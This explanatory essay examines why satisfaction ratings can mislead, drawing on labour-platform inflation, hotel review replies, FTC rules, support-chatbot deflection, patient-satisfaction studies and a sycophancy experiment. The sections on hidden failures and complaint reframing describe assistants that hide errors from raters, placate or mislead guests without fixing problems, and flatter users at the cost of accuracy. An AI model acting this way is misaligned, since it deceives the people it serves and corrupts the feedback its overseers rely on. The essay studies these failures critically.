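Public ratings could have risen because the workers were getting better, so the researchers looked for other measures of employer satisfaction. For ten months, the platform had also asked employers for a private rating that it showed to nobody else. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public.

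For the longer period, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the written comments. When they applied it to later comments, it predicted a much smaller rise in ratings than had occurred. They estimated that more than half of the actual rise came from employers lowering their standards. This is an underestimate if the comments had also become kinder.

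Their explanation is that employers were reluctant to give bad ratings, some because they feared retaliation and others because they didn't want to harm the worker. As perfect ratings become more common, a four-star rating hurts a worker more, so employers become less willing to give one, which makes perfect ratings more common still. The platform then provided a test by publishing the private ratings in anonymous batches. Those ratings began to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Anonymity wasn't enough to keep employers candid once their ratings affected someone's livelihood.

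Hotel guests may feel the same about a porter they liked. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation when ratings are impersonal, as with products, so a form about "the hotel" might get franker answers than one about a named employee.

On eBay, sellers sometimes pressured unhappy buyers by threatening to answer a negative rating with one of their own. According to *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011), this became such a problem that in January 2008 eBay allowed sellers to leave only positive feedback for buyers. The change removed the threat, but ratings of buyers also lost most of their value.

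### When the hotel replies

Replying to reviews in public may discourage complaints. Proserpio and Zervas (2017), in *Online reputation management*, found that hotels which began to reply gained 0.12 stars and received 12% more reviews, with fewer but longer negative ones. The researchers argue that unsatisfied guests are less likely to leave a short, "indefensible" review when they expect the hotel to scrutinise it. "It is almost like someone is looking behind your shoulder," Zervas said in *Want to improve your business's online ratings?* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes the journal. By this explanation, ratings rose even though guests were no more satisfied.

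Some of the missing reviews may have been unfair. But a guest who slept badly may also have little to say beyond "terrible night", and may not want to argue with the manager. Star ratings alone aren't enough to tell her review from an unfair one.

Chevalier and colleagues found the opposite effect on ratings. They expected replies to encourage complaints, because a reply shows guests that a manager is listening and might act. In the six weeks after 1,807 hotels first replied on TripAdvisor, they averaged about 1.2 more reviews than in the six weeks before, on a base of 4.5, and ratings fell by 0.06 stars. Ratings fell by 0.14 stars among hotels whose first replies went to reviews averaging under three stars. Hotels that first replied to better reviews saw no significant change, though the researchers warn against reading this contrast as cause and effect.

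Proserpio and Zervas compared TripAdvisor with Expedia, using Texas hotels that replied only on TripAdvisor. Chevalier and colleagues object that such a hotel may favour TripAdvisor's customers in other ways. They instead compared TripAdvisor with Priceline and Orbitz, where no hotel could reply. Their comparison looks cleaner on this point, but they left out cheaper hotels and followed guests for ten weeks at most. Both studies found that replies bring in more reviews. Whether replies also discourage complaints is unsettled and may depend on whether guests read them as an invitation or a warning.

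### Fines, filters and the law

Some businesses have punished complaints openly. In 2014, newspapers reported that the Union Street Guest House, a small hotel in Hudson, New York, had a policy of keeping $500 of a wedding couple's deposit for every negative review that anyone in their party posted. The hotel then said the policy had been a joke.

Two years later, Congress passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which voids terms in standard-form contracts that forbid or penalise honest reviews. The act doesn't stop a company from collecting honest reviews and hiding the bad ones. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the online clothing retailer Fashion Nova of automatically publishing four- and five-star reviews while holding back hundreds of thousands of lower ones. In 2022, Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle the case.

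An FTC rule on reviews took effect in October 2024. According to Mondaq's *Early Reviews Are In*, it bars companies from suppressing reviews because they are negative, using threats or intimidation to get them removed, or paying for reviews on condition that they are favourable. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. The FTC first used the rule publicly in December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies, according to Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance*.

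In one of the lawsuits that followed in October 2026, the FTC alleges that Digital Forensics, a company that sold help to victims of sexual blackmail, sent dissatisfied customers to fake versions of a well-known complaints website, where nothing they wrote would appear. It also allegedly gave refunds only to customers who agreed not to criticise it. Yet Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) points out that none of the counts concerns suppressing criticism. The three about reviews all concern fake positive ones.

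The rule also covers less than its summary suggests. *FTC Consumer Review Rule Warning Letters Target A Digital Marketplace Cornerstone*, by the lawyer Anthony DiResta, quotes the rule's definition of a consumer review, which includes only evaluations published on a website or platform that displays them. A check-out survey that only the hotel's managers see and the private thumbs-up ratings that a developer uses to train an assistant both seem to fall outside that definition. This rule therefore seems to leave companies free to choose whom they ask for those scores.

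### Cases that close without a solution

A company can also make complaining so slow that people give up. With automated customer service this can happen by accident, because the company may count a customer who gave up as one it helped.

Teams that run support chatbots often track deflection, the share of enquiries that never reach a human employee. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) lists it as a common measure, alongside satisfaction surveys and effectiveness. Deflection makes sense as a measure of cost, but a guest who gives up and closes the chat counts as deflected, just like one who gets an answer from the assistant.

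China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) describes a woman whose smart lock failed and shut out her family, including a six-month-old baby. The manufacturer's hotline gave her an AI system and no way to reach a person. After about 50 minutes she paid for a locksmith herself. Measured by deflection rate, the call was a success because it never reached a human agent. The China Consumers Association, which disclosed the case, reported a notable increase in complaints about AI customer service in the first half of 2026, although the total number of complaints it handled fell by about 1%.

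KRCU's *Consumer Handbook*, from a Missouri radio station, reports figures published in 2026 by the Better Business Bureau, a North American non-profit that collects complaints about companies. Over 90% of the nearly 20,000 reviews mentioning AI since 2023 were negative, and complaints about AI and automation rose from 22,351 in 2023 to 33,809 in 2025. Many customers felt ignored when they couldn't reach a person.

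These figures don't mean that automated service fails 90% of the time, because people go to a complaints site when they are dissatisfied, and the BBB doesn't know how many others were content with a chatbot. Part of the rise could also reflect more companies using AI. A survey by the research firm Qualtrics is a better guide to how often these systems fail, because it covered people who had used AI for customer service regardless of whether they had complained. *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) reports that nearly one in five of them saw no benefit, four times the rate for AI use in general. The BBB's figures do suggest that when a company makes itself hard to reach, some customers give up on the chatbot and complain to an outside body instead, and those complaints may not appear on the company's own dashboard.

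Human reviewers typically check fewer than 5% of a contact centre's conversations, so some companies now also use language models to grade how well agents handled the rest. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models as graders on 3,000 real transcripts. Graders of this kind answer questions such as "Did the agent acknowledge the customer's concern?" An agent can get a yes without solving the problem. If the hotel rewarded its assistant mainly for answers like this one, the assistant could learn to acknowledge every complaint about the cold shower without getting it fixed.

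The graders were also inconsistent. The researchers changed details that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the agent's name, or replaced "I understand" with "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that". Across all these changes, the verdict flipped in 5.4% to 13.0% of comparisons, depending on the model.

### When the guest can't see the failure

People can't complain about failures they never discover. RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings, can therefore reward an assistant for hiding its mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes when this happens. In one example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the user judges the work from a log. The assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If users rate a log without errors above one with errors, training can teach the assistant to hide errors.

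In the hotel version, a guest who is going out for the day might ask the assistant to have a leaking pipe repaired. Half of such repairs succeed, which is worth 10 to her, and half make the leak worse. A failed repair is worth -5 to her if the assistant tells her, because she can move her things, and -8 if it doesn't. If the assistant always reports the outcome, the service is worth 2.5 to her on average, and she also estimates its value at 2.5.

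Now suppose the assistant reports only successes. When she hears nothing, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the repair failed and a 75% chance that the plumber hasn't come yet, which she values at 0. She therefore values silence at −2 and the service at (10 − 2)/2 = 4, though the service is really worth (10 − 8)/2 = 1. If she rates the assistant before she returns to her room, it gets a higher rating by hiding failures. Hiding them would lower its rating only if she took silence to mean that the chance of a failed repair was above 62.5%.

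Lang and colleagues describe such cases with two kinds of error. On some occasions the person thinks the outcome is better than it is, and on others worse. Averaged over all occasions:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

They define two faults by comparing a policy, the assistant's way of behaving, with a reference policy. Deceptive inflation means that the policy increases both the average overestimate and the apparent value. The assistant that reports only successes does this, because it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 3 and the apparent value from 2.5 to 4. Overjustification means that the policy reduces both the average underestimate and the true value, so the assistant corrects a bad impression but does more harm than good.

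For example, suppose a repair always succeeds and is worth 10 to the guest, but she takes silence to mean there is a 70% chance nobody came. A quiet repair then looks worth only 3 to her. If the assistant sends her photographs all through dinner, the interruptions reduce the value to 8, but she can see that she is getting all 8. She now knows exactly what happened, but is worse off than if the plumber had worked quietly. Her suspicion causes this loss, although more suspicion would have protected the guest with the leaking pipe.

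According to the main theorem, if the policy that looks best to the raters isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation because that policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that training has unlimited ratings to learn from. It doesn't predict how often real systems will have either fault.

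Training could in principle correct for what raters can't see, if the developer knew what the raters believed about the hidden part. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four small test settings. Standard training led to the wrong action in all four, while the corrected version led to the right one in three, though the researchers acknowledge that one of those was luck. Sometimes the ratings don't contain the information needed for a correction. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no number of ratings could reveal how much the user would mind that setting.

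The analysis also leaves out false claims, which are an easier way to mislead a rater. It assumes that what people see depends only on what happened and not directly on what the system tells them, so it doesn't cover an assistant that says it made a booking when it didn't.

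## How can an unmet need still end in a good rating?

In complaint reframing, the assistant changes how a guest sees a problem without fixing it. A guest who complained about a cold room may then answer the survey honestly and still give a good rating, even though the room is still cold. The hotel hears from as many guests as before, but they judge the same stay more kindly.

### Performance minus expectation

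The standard theory of satisfaction explains why this can work. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), the marketing scholar Richard Oliver modelled satisfaction as a function of what customers expect and of disconfirmation, the gap between what they expected and what they think they got. A simplified version keeps only the gap. If P is performance as the guest perceives it and E is what she expected, both out of 10, her star rating might be:

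rating = 3 + 0.5(P − E)

A guest who expected an 8 and finds a cold room worth 6 gives 2 stars. If the hotel repairs the heating, P rises to 8 and she gives 3. If the assistant instead persuades her that nobody should expect more than a 6 from an old building in January, E falls to 6 and she also gives 3. An algorithm that trains the assistant on ratings rewards both equally, and persuading her takes just one message.

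The formula also implies that an improvement raises ratings only temporarily if guests come to expect what a hotel usually provides. A hotel that improves from 6 to 8 gets better ratings for a while, then falls back to 3 stars, the same rating as a worse hotel whose guests expect little.

In Oliver's full model, expectation also affects satisfaction directly, and a two-stage field study of people who had and hadn't received a flu inoculation supported the model. Suppose each point of expectation directly adds 0.2 stars, because people who look forward to a stay judge it more favorably. Lowering E from 8 to 6 then gains a star through the gap but loses 0.4 directly, so the guest in the cold room gives 2.6 instead of 3. Persuasion still raises the rating, though less than a repair does. This example is still too simple, since *An Extended Perspective on the Antecedents of Satisfaction* found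 that expectations, disconfirmation and satisfaction are related differently in satisfied and dissatisfied consumers.

A company can also build customers' resistance to service failures before any occur. Mikolon, Quaiser and Wieseke call this customer inoculation, and in *Don't try harder* they tested it in a field experiment with 1,254 airline customers. It reduced the drop in satisfaction when a failure occurred and did no harm when none did. The researchers say this second result distinguishes inoculation from managing expectations.

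### Cooling the guest out

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1952) described the social side of reframing in *On Cooling the Mark Out*, starting from the confidence game. The victim, or mark, may go to the police after swindlers take his money, so one of the swindlers sometimes stays behind to console him until he can accept the loss and go home quietly. Goffman saw restaurant hostesses and the complaint departments of large stores doing the same job. A store needs such a "cooler" even more than a gang does because it can't leave town afterward.

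In Goffman's account, much of the anger comes from an injury to the person's self-image. The mark thought he was shrewd, and the customer thought he was someone waiters treat properly. The cooler, whose job is to calm the person down, tries to ease that injury but doesn't undo the loss. A manager may listen patiently to a complaint, "knowing that the full expression of a complaint is likely to weaken it". Other coolers stall or offer money.

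A hotel assistant has similar options with the guest in the cold room. The simplest is to offer sympathy instead of arranging a repair. Guests count courtesy as part of the service, so a warm apology can raise P even if the room stays at 15 degrees.

Another tactic is to compare her room with something worse, such as the hotel across the square, which has had no hot water since Monday. Shepperd and McNulty (2002), in *The Affective Consequences of Expected and Unexpected Outcomes*, describe a theory that fits this tactic, in which people are displeased when an outcome falls short of the alternative they have in mind and elated when it exceeds it. The guest's expectation is one such alternative, but the assistant can give her a lower one without denying that the hotel promised better.

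The assistant can also shift the blame. De Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, review research suggesting that customers forgive a failure more readily when they think the firm had little control over it or the cause is temporary. An assistant that says "last night's storm knocked out the boiler" will therefore probably get a better rating than one that says "we've been putting off a new boiler since spring", regardless of which explanation is true.

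The assistant can also cast doubt on the request by telling the guest that people sleep better in cool rooms and that nobody else has complained. According to Goffman, human coolers ease their own guilt with similar thoughts, telling themselves that the customer didn't really need the service and that complaints are "a sign of bile, not a sign of injury". An assistant that learned to say such things would resemble one that steered users away from booking after researchers trained it on simulated approval.

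Finally, the assistant can send a gift just before the survey, like the glass of wine mentioned earlier. A bar voucher would be worth just as much to the guest if it arrived the day after the survey, but it wouldn't raise the score.

Some marks who refuse to be cooled raise a "squawk", a formal complaint to somebody with power. Others may turn "sour", outwardly accepting the outcome but withdrawing their goodwill. A survey will easily miss a sour guest who says it's fine, gives a 7 and never comes back. Psychotherapists watch for something similar. Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, list "compliance without agreement" as a sign of strain between therapist and client. They asked 22 mental health experts to assess how three language models would respond to moments of strain in scripted conversations. The experts rated the responses only moderately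 effective, partly because the models moved to problem-solving too soon.

Goffman thought coolers found the work distasteful because they couldn't help feeling some guilt towards the person they were placating. That guilt probably limits how much a hostess will placate guests instead of helping them, but it doesn't constrain a training algorithm.

### What a hotel owes a guest who complains

Most of these tactics can also be used honestly. If a guest expects a sea view because she misread the listing for a courtyard room, correcting her lowers E but also gives her a more accurate idea of what she bought. A hotel that blames a storm for its broken boiler may be telling the truth. And if Goffman is right that bad service insults people, an apology helps repair the insult, which replacing the boiler doesn't do.

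Research on complaints often uses a theory of justice that allows for a good rating despite an unmet need. Customers judge whether the remedy was fair (distributive justice), whether the process was fair (procedural justice) and whether the staff treated them well (interactional justice). On this view, an apology and an explanation are part of what the hotel owes the guest. Explaining can go too far, though, as in the overjustification case, where photographs of a repair kept interrupting a guest's dinner.

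We can tell most of the honest cases from the others by asking whether the guest would give the same rating if she knew what the assistant knew. Suppose the hotel's records show that the boiler has been failing since October and that a warm room is free on the third floor. The guest who learned to expect a 6 gives 3 stars. If she saw the records, her expectation would return to 8 and her rating to 2, or lower if she resented the way the assistant had handled her. The guest who misread the listing would still give 3 stars after seeing every record. The voucher passes this test if the first guest would still consider it fair compensation after hearing about the free room.

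The informed-guest test has to include whatever the assistant could easily have checked, because an assistant that never looked at the boiler records knows nothing that could change the guest's mind. A rating can also fall for reasons unrelated to the guest's need, for example if she learns that her neighbour paid half as much for the same room. And some people would stay content even with all the facts, because after years of cold rooms they no longer want better, a problem known as adaptive preferences. The test therefore detects satisfaction that depends on ignorance, but it can miss a need that the guest has stopped recognising.

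### Can a failure end better than no failure?

When a company handles a complaint well, the customer might end up happier than if nothing had gone wrong. Marketing researchers call this the service recovery paradox. Hart, Heskett and Sasser wrote in 1990 that a good recovery can "create more goodwill than if things had gone smoothly in the first place".

Disconfirmation offers an explanation, because after a failure the customer forms a new expectation about how the firm will handle it. Suppose a guest's heating fails, and the guest expects a recovery worth 4 but gets one worth 8. The formula gives 5 stars when applied to the recovery. A guest whose heating always worked, and who expected an 8 and got an 8, gives only 3 stars. Taken literally, the formula implies that a hotel could raise its ratings by letting small things break and then fixing them very well.

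The evidence is mixed on the paradox that customers can be more satisfied after a strong recovery than if nothing had failed. De Matos and his co-authors combined studies that made this comparison, leaving out one study of about 48,000 people that would have outweighed the others. Across 18 samples with 7,502 people, satisfaction was higher on average after the recovery, with a correlation of 0.125, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Individual correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.60, so in some studies customers were clearly less satisfied after the failure, despite the recovery.

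The gain didn't carry over to people's intention to buy again, where the correlation was −0.07 across 12 samples with 7,788 people. De Matos and colleagues report this as not significant (p = 0.068), although their confidence interval, from −0.143 to −0.002, just excludes zero. Either way, there is no sign of a benefit. They found none for word of mouth or corporate image either, though from far fewer people. These results are based on what customers said they would do, so they don't show whether customers actually returned.

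Hotels look like an exception. The correlation with satisfaction was 0.495 in the four hotel samples, compared with 0.044 for restaurants and −0.057 for other services. In the two hotel samples with data on buying again, the correlation with that outcome was 0.324. Two samples are limited evidence, but they make the overall result a poor basis for telling a hotel manager that the goodwill won't last.

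In role-play experiments with business students, Magnini, Ford and colleagues (2007) found the paradox most likely when the customer doesn't see the failure as severe and has had no earlier failure with the firm. Most guests at a tourist hotel are there for the first time, so they are more likely to meet the second condition than customers of a neighbourhood restaurant. Severity matters at any business. If a delay at the hotel desk makes a guest miss her flight, de Matos and colleagues think it unlikely that any recovery will restore her satisfaction, let alone increase it.

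The paradox suggests that a customer can give a high rating just after a recovery without being any more willing to return. It isn't evidence that firms manipulate their customers, because a strong recovery may include a real remedy.

### Language models as complaint handlers

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) simulated complaint handling by seven language models. They built 2,500 scenarios in five industries, including hotels, from real complaints posted on X, and generated the missing background. Another language model played the customer. It had the whole story but revealed it gradually, while the agent started with only a short summary and the company's record. The agent could apologise, ask questions, promise a review, give refunds or compensation within set rules, and offer up to $200 in goodwill credit.

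A judge model, GPT-5, then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on the three kinds of justice. Separately, a smaller model recorded whether the customer accepted the outcome and how much goodwill the agent offered. These were the results for hotels:

| Agent | Customer accepted | Average justice score | Average goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 3.43 | $85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90% | 3.55 | $77 |
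| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 3.03 | $91 |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 2.85 | $77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 2.39 | $20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 2.32 | $67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 2.56 | $59 |

Customers generally accepted an agent's handling of complaints more often when the judge scored it higher, but there were exceptions. They accepted Llama's handling about as often as GPT-4o's, although the judge scored Llama's almost half a point lower. Gemini scored higher than Llama, but customers accepted its handling much less often. In a further experiment, giving GPT-5 written procedures to follow raised its justice score from 3.45 to 3.92 but acceptance only from 97.5% to 98.8%, so a hotel that tracked acceptance alone would hardly have noticed the improvement.

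The agents often offered money before they understood the complaint. Qwen3-32B made a goodwill offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed about 19% of the relevant details. GPT-4o mini did so in 63% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 31%. When the researchers gave agents the full story from the start, all three justice scores improved and the agents offered somewhat more goodwill. Most models also offered more for more serious complaints, so Ng and colleagues conclude that the agents struggle less with recognising how bad a failure is than with finding out about it and acting on it over several turns.

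The paper distinguishes between engagement maintenance and resolution advancement. Engagement maintenance means keeping the customer in the conversation by responding to concerns and managing frustration. Resolution advancement means finding out what remains unsolved and moving towards an outcome the customer can accept. An agent can be good at the first and poor at the second. Across all industries, Llama's conversations lasted about ten turns, as long as GPT-5's, but achieved much less. Complaints about noise and the room environment, such as those of a guest above a loading dock or in a cold room, were among the ten worst-handled of the 184 categories. Complaints with an obvious remedy, such as a wrong product, were handled better.

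In one hotel case, a shower wouldn't shut off and the guest had to change rooms at one in the morning. When she asked what had happened, the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, apologised and immediately gave her a $169 refund and a $100 credit. She asked again why maintenance couldn't stop the shower, and the agent confirmed the payments and said it was glad to have made things right. She thanked it but said she still wished for more explanation. The refund may well have been fair, since nobody could undo the disruption to her night. But she never got an answer to her question, and nothing in the conversation suggests that anyone fixed the shower.

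The agents showed these habits without being trained on the customers' ratings. The researchers had instructed them to address the dissatisfaction, support retention and use the smallest remedy that would work. Training can reduce the habits. After Ng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on hand-picked examples of good handling, its justice score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, acceptance rose from 79% to 96%, and average goodwill fell from $86 to $45.

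The simulation has no human agents for comparison, and GPT-5 played the customer in the main runs, judged the results and competed as an agent. As a check, people scored a sample of the conversations and ranked them much as GPT-5 did, and other judge models ranked the agents in broadly the same order. A larger limitation here is that nothing is ever repaired. The simulated customer treats any clear promise as a commitment, and acceptance means only that she stops asking for more. An agent could therefore win her acceptance by promising to send an engineer by six, and the simulation would end before the engineer was due.

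## How closely do ratings follow what people received?

In medicine and in tests of AI assistants, ratings reflect only some of what people received. Checking this takes evidence other than the ratings. Medicine has plenty, because hospitals record infections and governments register deaths. Researchers can also test an AI assistant on questions with known answers and then ask people to rate it. Few hotels have any such evidence of how well their guests slept, such as readings from a noise meter in the corridor.

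### Satisfied patients and the risk of death

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) found that the American patients who were happiest with their doctors were also more likely to die in the following years. The study used a national survey that interviews the same people over two years. In the first year, 51,946 adults reported how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the five answers, sorted people into four groups from least to most satisfied, and compared the groups' medical care in the second year. They also counted deaths up to the end of 2006 among the 36,428 people who joined the survey between 2000 and 2005.

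The table compares the most satisfied group with the least satisfied, after adjustment for age, income, insurance, health, earlier use of care and other differences.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | −8% | −16% to 0% |
| Odds of a hospital admission | +12% | +2% to +23% |
| Total spending | +8.8% | +1.6% to +16.6% |
| Spending on prescription drugs | +9.1% | +2.3% to +16.4% |
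| Risk of death | +26% | +5% to +53% |

About 1% of the people in the study died each year, so a 26% higher risk means between two and three extra deaths a year for every thousand patients.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that some doctors please patients by giving them what they ask for. Patients often request tests and drugs that will do them little or no good, doctors often agree, and patients who get their way are more satisfied. But an unnecessary scan can lead to an unnecessary operation, which carries risks. Tying doctors' pay to satisfaction may make this worse. Fenton and colleagues describe advanced imaging for acute back pain as discretionary, and they cite research in which doctors were more likely to order it if their pay depended more on patient satisfaction. The extra admissions and drug spending in their own study fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't check whether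 any of the care was unnecessary.

Very ill people may also depend more on their doctors and like them better for it, in which case illness would explain both the satisfaction and the deaths. The researchers found that the most satisfied patients were in better health on average, and when they excluded patients who had poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the difference in the risk of death grew from 26% to 44%. These results weaken the illness explanation but don't rule it out. With other differences held constant, people who called their own health poor were more likely to be in the most satisfied group than people who called it excellent. A survey measures illness only roughly, so the adjustment may not have removed all of its effect.

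The risk of death also did not rise steadily with satisfaction. The two middle groups had risks 8% and 2% above the least satisfied group's, and neither difference was statistically significant. If doctors harmed patients by pleasing them, one might expect a steadier rise, unless only the most compliant doctors do any damage. The spending result depends heavily on the adjustments, since the raw difference between the most and least satisfied groups was under 2%. Some people may simply be inclined both to think well of their doctors and to accept whatever treatment is offered.

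### Studies that point the other way

A year later, Doyle and colleagues (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*. Across 55 studies, they found 429 associations between a better patient experience and safer or more effective care, and 127 cases with no association. Only one of the 40 individual studies they examined had the opposite result. That study concerned the quality of clinical care, so the count doesn't seem to include Fenton and colleagues' finding about deaths. The count does include two studies of heart attack patients in which a better experience went with better survival.

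Doyle and colleagues found 61 positive associations between patients' ratings of their care and self-assessed health, and 36 null results. For outcomes that a clinician or a medical record supplied, they found 29 positive associations and 11 null results. The positive share was, if anything, a little higher for these objective outcomes. If the link arose because cheerful people rate both their health and their doctors highly, it should have been strongest for self-assessed health.

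The evidence was strongest on whether patients follow their treatment. The review cites an analysis of 127 studies, 125 of which linked better communication by doctors with patients doing what the doctor recommended. A clear explanation plausibly improves both the rating and the outcome, because a patient who understands why she needs her tablets is more likely to take them and is also well placed to say whether anybody explained it.

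The review's main weakness is that it counts weak and strong associations equally, and a single study could contribute several. The researchers also warn that journals may prefer positive results, and that association doesn't prove that improving patients' experience would improve their health.

A more recent review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), found a less consistent link with safety. The researchers identified 30 suitable studies from 2000 to 2023, most of them about hospital inpatients in the United States. In seven, better experience consistently went with better safety. Six found no association, and 17 found an association on some measures but not on others. No study found that worse experience went with better safety. None was a randomised trial, and the researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

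Most researchers measured patients' overall satisfaction. It was the only measure in all six studies that found no link and in five of the seven that found consistently positive links, so the six null results are weak evidence for asking about specific things instead.

Some of the safety measures were also based on opinion. Twelve studies compared patients' experience with "safety culture", which researchers measured by surveying people, mostly hospital staff. In one, patients gave lower ratings to hospitals where more nurses had given failing grades for safety. That agreement is some evidence that patients' ratings reflect safety, because nurses see mistakes that patients don't. But the ratings could also agree because understaffing makes both nurses and patients unhappy.

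### Could both results be right?

Four of the five questions Fenton and colleagues asked patients were about what had happened to them, such as how often the doctor explained things clearly, rather than how pleased they were. The reviews' coverage of factual questions therefore can't explain why their results differed from Fenton's.

Another possibility is that ratings work better for comparing hospitals than for comparing patients. Suppose one hospital is well run and another is badly run. In each, half the patients ask for a scan they don't need and get it. The scan pleases them but raises their complication rate by one percentage point.

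| Hospital | Scan? | Average rating | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | No | 8 | 2% |
| Well run | Yes | 9 | 3% |
| Badly run | No | 5 | 6% |
| Badly run | Yes | 6 | 7% |

The well-run hospital has an average rating of 8.5 and a complication rate of 2.5%, while the badly run one has an average of 5.5 and a rate of 6.5%. Anyone who chooses between them by rating will choose the safer one. Within each hospital, though, complications are more common among patients who give higher ratings. If the well-run hospital notices that scans raise ratings and scans everyone, its average rating rises to 9 and its complication rate to 3%. This is causal Goodhart again, because the rating was a good guide to hospitals until the hospital used it to decide whom to scan.

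Doyle and colleagues mixed comparisons between patients with comparisons between organisations, and King and colleagues found five studies whose results changed with the level or type of analysis. But the explanation still has a gap, because Fenton and colleagues compared patients of both good and bad doctors across the whole country. For the explanation to hold there, the harm from pleasing patients would have to outweigh the benefit of having a good doctor. It doesn't in the invented example, where higher ratings generally go with fewer complications across all four rows.

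The medical evidence supports using poor ratings as a reason to look more closely at a hospital, since the reviews found almost no cases in which a worse experience went with better care. But a hospital with good ratings may still be unsafe, and ratings can't show whether a particular treatment was necessary.

### An accurate assistant that people liked less

Researchers can test an AI assistant more directly than they can test a doctor, because they can give it thousands of questions with known answers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this with four versions of one language model, GPT-5.4-mini, and then had people use and rate them. The study was about sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism.

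The four versions, called personas, differed only in their standing instructions. The objective persona had to put accuracy first, point out errors and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, while staying respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona had to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concern. The hard-sycophantic persona had to agree with users even when it had information that contradicted them, and never tell them they were wrong. The baseline received no such instructions, so it shows how the model ordinarily behaves.

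On a general knowledge test without any pressure from a user, all four personas answered 53% to 54% of questions correctly, so the persona instructions hadn't changed what the model knew. Naveed and Fain then used TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and had a simulated user keep arguing for another answer. By the end, the objective persona was still right on 81.9% of questions, the baseline on 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic persona on 8.7%. The gap depends on how hard the user pushes. In a milder test, where the user only questioned the answer, the personas wrongly changed it 4.2% to 15.4% of the time.

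In the first of two experiments with people, Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 participants to one of four personas. Each person discussed three proposals with the assistant: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated it on five-point scales. Average satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective persona and 4.41 for the baseline. People also trusted the objective persona less than the baseline, and found it less respectful than any of the other three.

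In the second experiment, another 198 people wrote two emails, one about a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They wrote a draft alone, asked their persona for feedback at least twice, and revised the draft themselves. A different language model then scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5, without information about which persona had given the feedback.

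| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective | Average gain in writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

The satisfaction column is from the first experiment, with adjustments for the topic and for people's initial opinions, confidence and familiarity with it.

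The persona that best resisted wrong answers got the lowest satisfaction ratings, by about half a point or more. But neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline for satisfaction, trust or respect. Naveed and Fain think this may be because the baseline was already sycophantic. On three tests of agreement, where 50% would be neutral, the baseline agreed with the user 72% to 80% of the time. An average of 4.41 out of 5 may also have left little room for higher ratings, much as five-star ratings had piled up on the online labour market.

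The ratings barely distinguished the other three personas. The hard-sycophantic persona abandoned correct answers far more readily than the baseline, yet people were about equally satisfied with both. A hotel that compared the two by guest ratings would have no reason to prefer the more accurate one.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, and the question of a four-day week has no correct answer, so their results don't show that people preferred wrong answers. The objective persona's main strength may have been of little use to someone who wanted to discuss an opinion, in which case its lower rating accurately reflected a less pleasant conversation. Its instructions also told it to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, so the experiment can't separate people's dislike of disagreement from their dislike of that style.

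The email task was a better test of whether criticism helps. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with about 7 for the soft-sycophantic persona. But final quality didn't differ significantly between the four groups. Every persona's adjusted average was within 0.05 points of the baseline's, and the confidence intervals ruled out differences of much more than 0.2, so flattery did no measurable harm to the writing. The emails may have been too easy to show a difference, though, since 64% of the participants described their English as advanced.

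The discussions did have one effect that might lower ratings. People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. This difference was clear, although the test across all four personas narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. It is unknown whether losing confidence did people any good. Someone who had been too sure of a weak argument would benefit from it but might still not enjoy it.

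### Choosing the assistant that agrees

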